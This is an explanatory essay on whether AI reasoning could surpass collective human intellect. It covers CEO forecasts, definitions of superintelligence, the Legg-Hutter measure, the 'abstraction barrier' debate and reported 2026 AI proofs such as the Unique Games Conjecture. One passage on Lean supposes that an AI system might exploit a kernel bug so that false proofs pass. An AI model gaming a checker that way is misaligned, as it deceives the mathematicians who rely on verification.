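# Could AI reasoning surpass collective human intellect, and what would a very large number of AI instances imply?

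## What would it mean for AI to surpass collective human intellect?

Collective human intellect is the best that a large, well-organised group of people can achieve on a problem, with their tools and records. A research field or a big engineering firm can work out things that none of its members could work out alone. Artificial intelligence (AI) would surpass collective human intellect if AI systems reliably reasoned better than such groups across most kinds of problem. Comparisons between machines and people used to involve one machine and one person, such as a chess champion. A large group of people is now a more natural comparison because a company can run a very large number of copies of an AI system at once.

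### The public forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at Davos in January 2026 that he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He cited the pace of progress but did not say how he would measure smartness.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work on a task by itself for days or weeks and use a computer as a remote employee would. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or a shared one. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He did not expect it to solve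 everything at once, because cells take time to grow and particle physicists who lack data might gain little from being smarter. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagined the country with 50 million inhabitants and thought it might be one to two years away, or considerably further.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that data centres might hold most of the world's "intellectual capacity" by the end of 2028 (The Tribune, *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch*, 2026). He conceded that the claim was extraordinary but thought it deserved serious consideration (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). He repeated the forecast in Washington in March (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, 2026). In December he told a podcast that humanity stood "on the eve of the singularity",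 a hypothetical point past which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also reports that he wanted governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people, and that he found it hard to have a strong intuition about what much smarter models could do.

All three men run companies that build AI and need investors to believe in it. Their forecasts show what people are claiming, but they are weak evidence that those claims will come true. The forecasts also make different comparisons, and we need to define some terms to tell them apart.

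### Models, instances and compute

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers train the model by giving it enormous amounts of text, and later tasks whose results can be scored, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its output. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. A language model handles text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and typically produces them one at a time, each depending on those before it.

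An instance is one running copy of a model. Two people who question the same chatbot at the same moment are using two instances, which have identical weights and differ only in their input. An agent is an instance that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or searching, to reach a goal. Training a large model takes a huge bank of computers, which the owner can then use to run copies of the model. Amodei's millions of copies come from this reuse, though the number that could run depends on the model and the hardware.

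Computing is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method does a job with a third of the operations, one computer using it can do as much of that work as three could before. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. They multiply yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10.

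Ten times the effective compute can run ten times as many instances of an existing model, train a larger model, or let each instance work longer on a problem. "Ten times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, so it doesn't describe the result of any of these uses. An instance that wrote fifty tokens a second without a break would produce more than three million words a day, but that volume wouldn't show whether any of its answers were correct.

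### Four readings of "smarter than all humans combined"

Surpassing collective human intellect can mean that AI systems do more total reasoning in a day than all people do. It can also mean that they outperform the strongest living person at a given task, the best organised team that people could assemble, or a whole civilisation, with its libraries, instruments, and institutions that carry knowledge from one generation to the next.

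Altman's forecast for 2028 is about total thinking, since it compares the intellectual capacity inside data centres with the capacity outside them. Musk's earlier date is about the best individual. His later one could be about total thinking or about civilisation, and his remarks don't make clear which. Amodei describes millions of copies, each of which must beat the best individual in most fields. Whether they would also make the best team depends on how well they work together, and he assumes that they could collaborate as humans do. Altman has also used a different standard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reports that he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it made scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own. Data centres could hold most of the world's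 "intellectual capacity" by some count without ever meeting that standard.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much the readings differ. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and nobody could fully prove it for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly alone, and announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles closed in 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

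Suppose an AI system had worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1980s. To surpass humans in total thinking, it would only have had to produce more reasoning about the theorem than all the mathematicians and amateurs of the time combined. It could have done that in an afternoon without finding a proof, just as generations of amateurs had tried and failed. To surpass the best individual, a single instance with access to the same journals would have had to find a proof in less than the seven years Wiles took.

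It is harder to estimate what the best team could have done, because nobody ever assembled it. Several hundred number theorists dividing up the work from the start would have caught the gap in Wiles's proof sooner, and might have found another route altogether. But they would not have finished hundreds of times faster than he did, because much of a long proof consists of steps that cannot start until an earlier one has finished, and extra workers do not shorten those steps.

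To surpass human civilisation in proving Fermat's Last Theorem, an AI system would have had to start from the mathematics of Fermat's day and reach a proof sooner than humanity did. It would have had to develop the theory of elliptic curves and modular forms, which Wiles's proof uses and which generations of mathematicians had developed for other reasons. It would also have had to establish the link between that theory and Fermat's equation, which Gerhard Frey proposed and Ken Ribet proved in the 1980s.

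When an instance of a model trained on human writing beats a mathematician, part of the credit belongs to the people who produced that writing. The win is still real, because the mathematician can use the same writing. But a win over an individual, or even a team, does not show how well the system would have done without the knowledge that human civilisation has accumulated.

### Why intelligence does not add up like weight

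Understanding does not add up the way weight does. Ten people who cannot follow a proof individually cannot follow it together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps explain this difference by distinguishing three ways in which a mind could be far beyond the human level. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry, which uses Bostrom's wording. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry. The gap between people and other animals gives an idea of what that could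 mean.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, compares this with baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. In another of the guide's examples, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one, unless they think of a clever way to split the search. Groups have to spend time and effort communicating and can share out only the parts of a task that can be done separately, so a single mind of comparable total speed should usually do at least as well. The guide's one counterexample is that the members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

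Amodei's country has all three of Bostrom's advantages at once, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them would achieve. Without the Nobel-level ability, it would be a large group of fast, ordinary minds, which would be enough for some work. If each independent attempt at a problem has a one in a hundred chance of success, and a correct answer is easy to recognise, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed about 63 per cent of the time. But more attempts don't help if the problem needs an idea that no member of the group can have. Bostrom thought the three advantages could eventually lead to one another, so the group might still design a mind capable of having that idea.

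A formal test exists for whether a group adds anything to its members. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write fᵢ(x) for what agent i produces alone on a problem x, and g for what the group produces when its n members interact in some arrangement I. The group shows collective intelligence when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

that is, when the group's result beats the result of its best member. Suppose five instances sit an exam separately. The best scores 80 and the others score about 60. If they then confer and produce a joint paper worth 75, they have comfortably beaten their own average and have failed the test. Anyone who could pick out the best member in advance would have done better to ask that member alone.

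Because the result also depends on I, having more members or better ones doesn't guarantee a pass. Li and colleagues point out that n agents who never read one another's output are n separate agents, however able each one is. Interaction matters in human groups too. In research by Anita Woolley and others, which Li and colleagues cite, a single underlying factor predicted how well a group did across varied tasks, and it depended more on the members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability. Whether groups of AI agents pass the test is an empirical question, and the results so far depend heavily on how the experimenters organise the group.

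One part of the definition fits this question poorly. Li and colleagues were studying a social platform where AI agents interact freely, so they also required the group to succeed "without a predefined interaction hierarchy or protocol". Human organisations owe much of their strength to hierarchies and protocols, such as peer review. A fair comparison between AI and human groups therefore has to keep the inequality but drop that condition.

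A group of AI instances could pass this test of collective intelligence without surpassing people. A hundred weak instances might together outperform the best one among them and still do worse than a competent undergraduate. A single instance could also, in principle, outperform any human team without help from its copies. AI would then have surpassed collective human intellect without showing any collective intelligence of its own.

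### Setting the bar

Genewein and colleagues offer a more exact standard. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, is not an ASI because it was superhuman in only one domain. An ASI may be a single system or a collective of millions of instances, since the definition depends only on performance. Both terms are based on a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence is a continuum on this scale, and AGI and ASI are rough regions of it.

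They use human "collective" to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. This makes the phrase "all humans combined" more precise. Eight billion people can do no better on a single problem than the best group that could be picked from them, and past a certain size, new members only hinder the group. Population size matters more when humanity works on many problems at once, as it normally does.

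Genewein and colleagues illustrate the standard with a contest between an ASI and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. The ASI must reliably beat them in less time, perhaps a tenth as long or less. With 20,000 experts and a tenfold speedup, it would have to do better in one year than people could with 200,000 person-years of skilled work.

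The definition limits the experts to technology from a fixed date because better tools make people more capable. Without that limit, the bar would rise with every advance, including advances in AI. The definition would then be self-defeating, because humans could meet any challenge by inventing an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that their experts could not do this with ten years and 2010 technology. They also considered calling a system an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improved its results. They rejected this definition partly because it could set the bar much higher, and partly because it makes it easy to forget that someone must still decide which results are worth having.

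The factor of ten is hard to apply to some kinds of work. If a medical question can be answered only by following patients for five years, no amount of intelligence will answer it in six months, unless the system finds a way to avoid the trial. Read strictly, a requirement of tenfold speed on virtually all tasks might exclude every possible system. It makes more sense to apply the requirement only to time spent thinking. The requirement of breadth matters more in practice because, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, a system's abilities may be jagged, far above the human level in one area and below it in another. A system could outperform the whole field of number theory and still not be an ASI because it fell short in other areas.

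Nobody can run this comparison directly, because it would require hiring a research field's worth of experts, taking away every tool invented since 2010, and waiting a decade. The closest substitute is to test AI on a problem that a real field has worked on for decades without solving, since the human attempt has already been made.

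## Why might machine reasoning go beyond the human level?

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he pointed out, so such a machine could design better ones. His standard is the best individual, a much lower bar than collective human intellect. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, expanded Good's remark into a step-by-step argument, which in simplified form runs:

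1. People will build a machine about as intelligent as a person.
2. If they do, a machine more intelligent than the cleverest person will follow.
3. If that happens, a later machine will be as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step holds only if nothing blocks it, such as a catastrophe, a ban, or a limit on how intelligent anything can be. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers (2012) expected superintelligent systems within centuries unless such an obstacle arose, a far more cautious timetable than today's AI executives give. The third step also depends on the mathematics of self-improvement, and the second needs a reason to think that the human level is not the limit.

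### The argument from evolution

Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. If natural selection shaped the brain under limits that have nothing to do with reasoning, and machines do not share those limits, then engineers could build a machine that reasons better than a person.

Human brains evolved under biological limits that computers do not share. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limits brain size at birth. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts, which our ancestors had to find as food. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. A computer chip switches billions of times a second, and its signals travel at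 a large fraction of the speed of light. Natural selection also favoured traits that helped people leave surviving offspring, and skill at abstract reasoning such as proving theorems was not one of them.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that civilisation probably began soon after a species became clever enough to start one. If so, humans are closer to the least intelligent minds that could build a civilisation than to the most intelligent.

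The second premise needs more care, because machines have limits of their own. The hardware that runs a large language model draws far more than 20 watts, and Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Removing a limit doesn't guarantee better reasoning either. A brain twice the size might be slower, since its signals would have further to travel. The argument makes it likely that reasoning can improve beyond the human level, but it doesn't establish how much effort that would take or whether current methods could achieve it.

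### What a digital mind can do that a brain cannot

A second argument is that a machine that reached the human level would soon surpass it. Digital systems have advantages over brains that grow with computing power, and computing power is growing. Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages.

One reason is that language models read and write faster than people. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it can take in several books in seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute needs more than six hours for one 100,000-word novel, and can pass on its contents only by talking or writing. The model writes more slowly than it reads, because each new token depends on the ones before it, but it still writes faster than anyone types.

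This bottleneck may have helped people. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whose work Genewein and colleagues discuss, argues that people had to develop compact models of the world and layers of abstraction because they can take in and give out far less information than their brains process. A machine without the bottleneck may never need such abstractions, and so may never learn to form them.

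An AI model can think faster in two ways. Faster chips produce each token sooner, so a long chain of reasoning takes less time, and extra chips let the model follow many chains at once. No amount of money lets a person do either. But Genewein and colleagues say that current models' gains from extra computing on the same question level off fairly quickly.

A language model's working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account when producing the next token. The window can hold whole books, while a person can keep only a handful of items in mind and has to write down the rest. The advantage is somewhat smaller than the window's size suggests, because current models still have difficulty with very long texts.

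A model can also change hardware, whereas a person has one brain, which ages and dies. Any sufficiently powerful computer can run the model, so its owner can move it to a faster machine, or stop it for a year and then resume it.

Copying may be the biggest difference between AI and people. The owner can copy an instance's weights and its memory state, which consists of the text in its context window and the stored results of processing that text. Suppose an agent has spent three days learning a large company's software. The owner can save its state and start a hundred agents from that point, each with the same three days of experience. When a human engineer leaves, her successor has to start from whatever she wrote down. The copies will also share any mistakes in what the first agent learned.

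The last advantage is the sharing of learning itself. During training, many copies of a model work through different examples at the same time. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every weight to reduce its error. The training system averages the gradients and applies the same change to every copy:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the n copies, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After the update, every copy has learned from all n sets of examples. By contrast, if thirty pupils each read a different book, each pupil has read only one.

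Copies of a model can pool what they learn because they start with the same weights and change together. If one copy trains on law for a month while another trains on chemistry, their weights drift apart, and a simple average of the two may be worse at both subjects than either specialist. Training a model on a new subject can also erode what it knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have methods for merging separately tuned models and for limiting forgetting, but these work less cleanly than copying. Instead, all the instances could send their hardest cases to a central model, which trains on them and sends the same update back to every instance. The instances would then learn together but lose some of the benefits of specialising.

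Shared records can mislead as well. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else act may not provide the causal information needed to learn how to make decisions. A hospital's records might show which patients a doctor withheld a drug from, but not what she noticed about them. An instance that learned from those records could copy her decisions without learning when they apply. For now, most models don't learn permanently from their work, because their weights stay fixed after training.

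### Train once, deploy many

Every copy of a model uses the same weights, so a developer pays for training only once. If a training run costs a billion dollars and its owner runs a million copies, training costs a thousand dollars per copy. By contrast, each new doctor has to go through medical school. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that spreading the cost across copies justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Such spending is a reason to expect better models as well as more of them.

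Epoch AI also argues that the arrangement gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Let T be the computing used to train a model, I the computing used to run it, and f(T, I) the output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The argument makes two assumptions:

- With the same model, twice as much computing for inference runs twice as many copies and produces twice as much output.
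- A developer can cut training computing by a factor x and keep output the same by raising inference computing by a factor xᶜ, where c is a constant.

The second assumption describes real choices. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it is cheap to run, or save on training and have the model make many attempts at each question. Now cut training all the way down to one unit by setting x equal to T. The output stays the same if inference rises to I × Tᶜ, so f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first assumption, output is proportional to inference, which gives

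f(T, I) = k × I × Tᶜ

for some constant k. Doubling both T and I multiplies the output by 2 × 2ᶜ. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and in that case twice the computing gives four times the output. A developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for inference could double both and get the work of four such operations for the price of two.

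The trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. It must eventually fail, because otherwise producing a token would take less than one arithmetic operation. The calculation also ignores that a large increase in AI output might lower prices. More importantly for the comparison with people, f measures the quantity of work, and extra copies may not help with a problem that no single copy can solve. So the formula is better evidence that AI will exceed humanity in total thinking than that it will have better ideas. The case for better ideas depends on the size of the training budget and on whether larger budgets keep producing more capable models.

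### A scale with no mark at the human level

The theoretical argument uses the Legg-Hutter score, the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in 2007. Both also worked on *From AGI to ASI*, which takes the score as inspiration for its informal definition of superintelligence but does not apply it literally. In symbols the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is an agent's rule for choosing actions and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. In words, an agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected scores on all computable tasks, with each task's weight halved for every extra bit of complexity. A task with a ten-bit program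 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. It drops those that its observations contradict, then chooses the action with the best expected long-term reward under the remaining hypotheses.

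Suppose AIXI sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. "Double each time" fits and predicts 32. Another rule also fits. If points are marked on a circle and every pair is joined by a straight line, the numbers match the most regions the lines can make inside the circle. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, and five give 16, but six give 31. Doubling has the shorter program, so AIXI would favor 32. If 31 appeared, it would discard doubling and keep the circle rule. Other agents can beat AIXI on some tasks, but none has a higher weighted average score across all tasks.

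No computer, however large, can run AIXI. To find which hypotheses fit the data, AIXI would have to determine what every program outputs, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason, because a shorter program that simulates the task might still be running. Researchers can approximate AIXI by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. These versions improve with more computing, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so checking them all soon takes too much computing to be practical.

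Human intelligence has no special place in this theory's formula. Scores above the human level exist all the way up to AIXI's, so by this measure human reasoning is not the highest kind possible. But the resources needed for each improvement could rise steeply just above the human level, which might put higher scores out of practical reach. The measure also includes countless tasks that nobody cares about. And K depends on the programming language in which the programs are written. Changing the language alters each K by no more than a fixed amount, which matters little in the limit but could change which of two real systems scores higher.

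Genewein and colleagues link the theory to current AI through compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and AIXI's predictions depend on finding the shortest descriptions of what it has seen. Training a huge model to predict the next token could therefore crudely approximate the ideal, and developers would then add planning. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments that this could lead to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive".

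### Does the brain solve problems, or the civilisation?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that individuals get the credit for problems that civilisation solves. On this view, a machine with a better brain would be like a very clever person, able to contribute to civilisation but not to replace it.

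History supports much of this. The human brain has changed little in the past 10,000 years, but what people can do with it has changed enormously. Genewein and colleagues give an example that fits Chollet's argument: Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive, even with all the relevant scientific texts available.

But brains matter too. Chimpanzees have lived among humans in zoos and laboratories for generations without learning any physics. Written knowledge is useful only to a mind that can understand it, and a better mind might learn more from the same books. AI systems can already read what humans have written, so they don't have to rediscover it all.

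AI instances could also build a civilisation of their own. An instance can leave proofs, software and notes for others to use, and developers can train the next model on the best of them. Human culture grows in a similar way, but each generation has to compress what it knows into speech and writing, and the next has to spend decades learning it. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a culture of superintelligent systems would eventually develop much faster, because its members could share experience directly.

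Chollet's objection is strong against a lone machine in a laboratory, but much weaker against millions of instances with access to everything people have written. It still sets a demanding standard, because a civilisation includes telescopes, hospitals and factories, and its members disagree in useful ways, which identical copies might not do. Its science also advances only as fast as its experiments allow. AI instances would need some equivalent of all this, or would have to keep using ours.

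### The abstraction barrier

People wrote nearly all the text that language models first learned from. Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the report *From AGI to ASI*, suggests that this may confine models to human concepts, a limit the report calls the abstraction barrier. On this view, a model can combine existing ideas faster than any person, but it cannot form a basic new idea such as force, because it has only received such ideas ready-made. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper about consciousness, makes the related claim that physical processes are continuous and only an agent that has experiences can divide them into meaningful symbols. That premise is contentious because it conflicts with the widespread view that the right computation could itself produce experience.

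Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. It seems highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

The conclusion is probably right, but it applies to people too, since no human reader of those texts reached general relativity either. Reaching it took more than two centuries, new instruments, new mathematics and many people. A fairer test would give a model what a particular discoverer had and ask for the next step. In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed such a test, which would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein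 completed in 1915.

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a reason to doubt that language models will get that far. He separates three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule, as when someone who knows that rain wets the street, and that it has rained, concludes that the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many wet streets after rain. Abduction works back from an observation to an explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He accepts that a model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not make the leap to the assumptions themselves, because so little data pointed to them. The Decoder reports that he does allow models everyday abduction, such as a doctor's choice of the likeliest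 disease from a known list, but not the invention of a cause that nobody has yet described.

Researchers have begun to build models for tests like Hassabis's. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes one built by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained it on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that later led to quantum theory and relativity. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But most of its answers failed, and they often just imitated the language of old physics books.

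*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers showed it a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. It managed some, all either single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model understood, in some sense, how to reverse an operation in a language it had never seen before, but this is much less than inventing a concept. It also produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its training data must have included some later text. If a model like this did produce relativity, its makers would first have to rule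 out that the theory had been in its training data.

Failures by such models are weak evidence for the barrier because the models are small. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather enough historical text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the systems of late 2026. A weak model trained on modern text would not discover general relativity either, if someone removed every trace of the theory from that text.

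Two other experiments tested whether models grasp the idea behind a discovery. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing picture, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's aether theory did not. It chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when the questions used the real names, but only 48 per cent when the researchers disguised them, about the same as guessing. The model still got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognised the formula. But memory of famous episodes can't fully explain the drop, because the model also lost most of its accuracy on two episodes that the researchers had made up.

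The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues, whose work 张 also describes, gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them but didn't find the single law of gravitation behind them all. Instead, it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. This result bears more directly on the barrier than the historical tests do, because the data contained the concept and the model missed it. But it came from one specialised model, and larger or differently trained systems might do better.

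Other evidence points the other way. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using human games. However, it had the rules, and each game ended with a clear result, which nature does not provide. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. AI systems have since produced harder mathematical results, such as a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although a proof can be very hard without containing a new concept.

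Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of instances could still far surpass a single person through speed and numbers. Developers might also get past the barrier by training systems on raw measurements and letting them act on the world to test their ideas. Machines would then have to wait for chemical reactions and growing organisms, as people do, and progress might slow to the pace of experimental science.

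*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can invent simple theories to explain artificial worlds with hidden laws. This would avoid leaked answers and the need for laboratory experiments. If the systems succeeded there but found nothing comparable in real physics, part of the reason might be that physics has few simple, testable revolutions left. According to the paper, it is too early to conclude that.

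## What has AI already done that organised human effort had not?

Mathematics allows a more direct test than physics, because a proof needs no laboratory and other people can check it. Its famous unsolved problems also have a record of human attempts, often spanning decades. The people who made those attempts were never a well-coordinated team as Genewein and colleagues define it, so an AI system that solves such a problem has outperformed an actual research field but not the best possible one.

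AI systems answered many such questions in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI started training a new internal model on August 28, and by September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One of its proofs showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. People had solved only one of the seven before. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 and thought almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

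Mathematicians can still check many AI proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean has had bugs that let through false proofs, and an AI system that tried hard enough might exploit one. But Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had so far needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed.

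### Unique Games and L = BPL

Suppose a teacher wants to split a class between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. For a large class, nobody knows a fast way to find the best split. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that guarantees about 87.8 per cent as many separated pairs as the best split. Thousands of scheduling and design problems have this form, and for many of them researchers had a decent approximation but did not know whether a better one existed.

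In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would answer the question for a whole family of problems at once. A unique game has a set of variables, each of which can take one of k values, and a set of rules that each link two variables. Once one variable has a value, the rule allows exactly one value for the other. If some assignment obeys all the rules, it is easy to find: try each value for one variable and follow the rules to the rest. Khot's conjecture is about games in which a few rules have to be broken. For any small number ε, he proposed, there is a k that makes it NP-hard to distinguish

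- games in which some assignment obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, from
- games in which no assignment obeys more than a share ε.

With ε at 0.01, that means distinguishing a game that is 99 per cent solvable from one that is at most 1 per cent solvable. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. If they are right and the conjecture is true, 87.8 per cent is the most that a fast method can guarantee the teacher.

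Experts disagreed about whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true. In 2018 a group that included Khot and Dor Minzer completed the proof of a weaker version, and people were still making progress when OpenAI's model overtook them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer, now a professor at MIT, heard rumours of an AI proof on September 11, 2026, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result before the AI proof came out.

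OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson published the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it, but she also wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that resembles neither of the two codes researchers had mostly relied on. The release also included proofs about problems like the teacher's that don't use Khot's conjecture.

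Moshkovitz's reaction bears on the abstraction barrier, the idea that models trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. The proof depends on the new code, a mathematical object that no specialist had thought of. People had already defined this type of object and knew it was useful for this purpose, so the code is a smaller invention than the concept of force. Still, it makes the barrier seem much less plausible than it did a year earlier.

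The same release settled L = BPL, the question of whether randomness helps a computer with very little memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million characters, that is enough to keep track of a few positions and little else. BPL is the class it can solve if it may also toss coins and occasionally be wrong. For example, someone lost in a maze can explore it by choosing corridors at random, which requires remembering only the current junction and the number of steps taken. In 2004 Omer Reingold found a way to explore the maze without random choices, using similarly little memory. L = BPL extends his result from mazes to every problem in BPL.

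Hardly anyone doubted that L = BPL, and a group of researchers had been trying to prove it. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right reference table. Most people in the field expected that it could not, but OpenAI's model proved that it could. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a month later an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The result rules out a class of very large quantum speedups. Aaronson had written in 2019 about a human attempt to prove the conjecture that turned out to be wrong.

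### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes below a million, about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. In its simplest form, the Riemann hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

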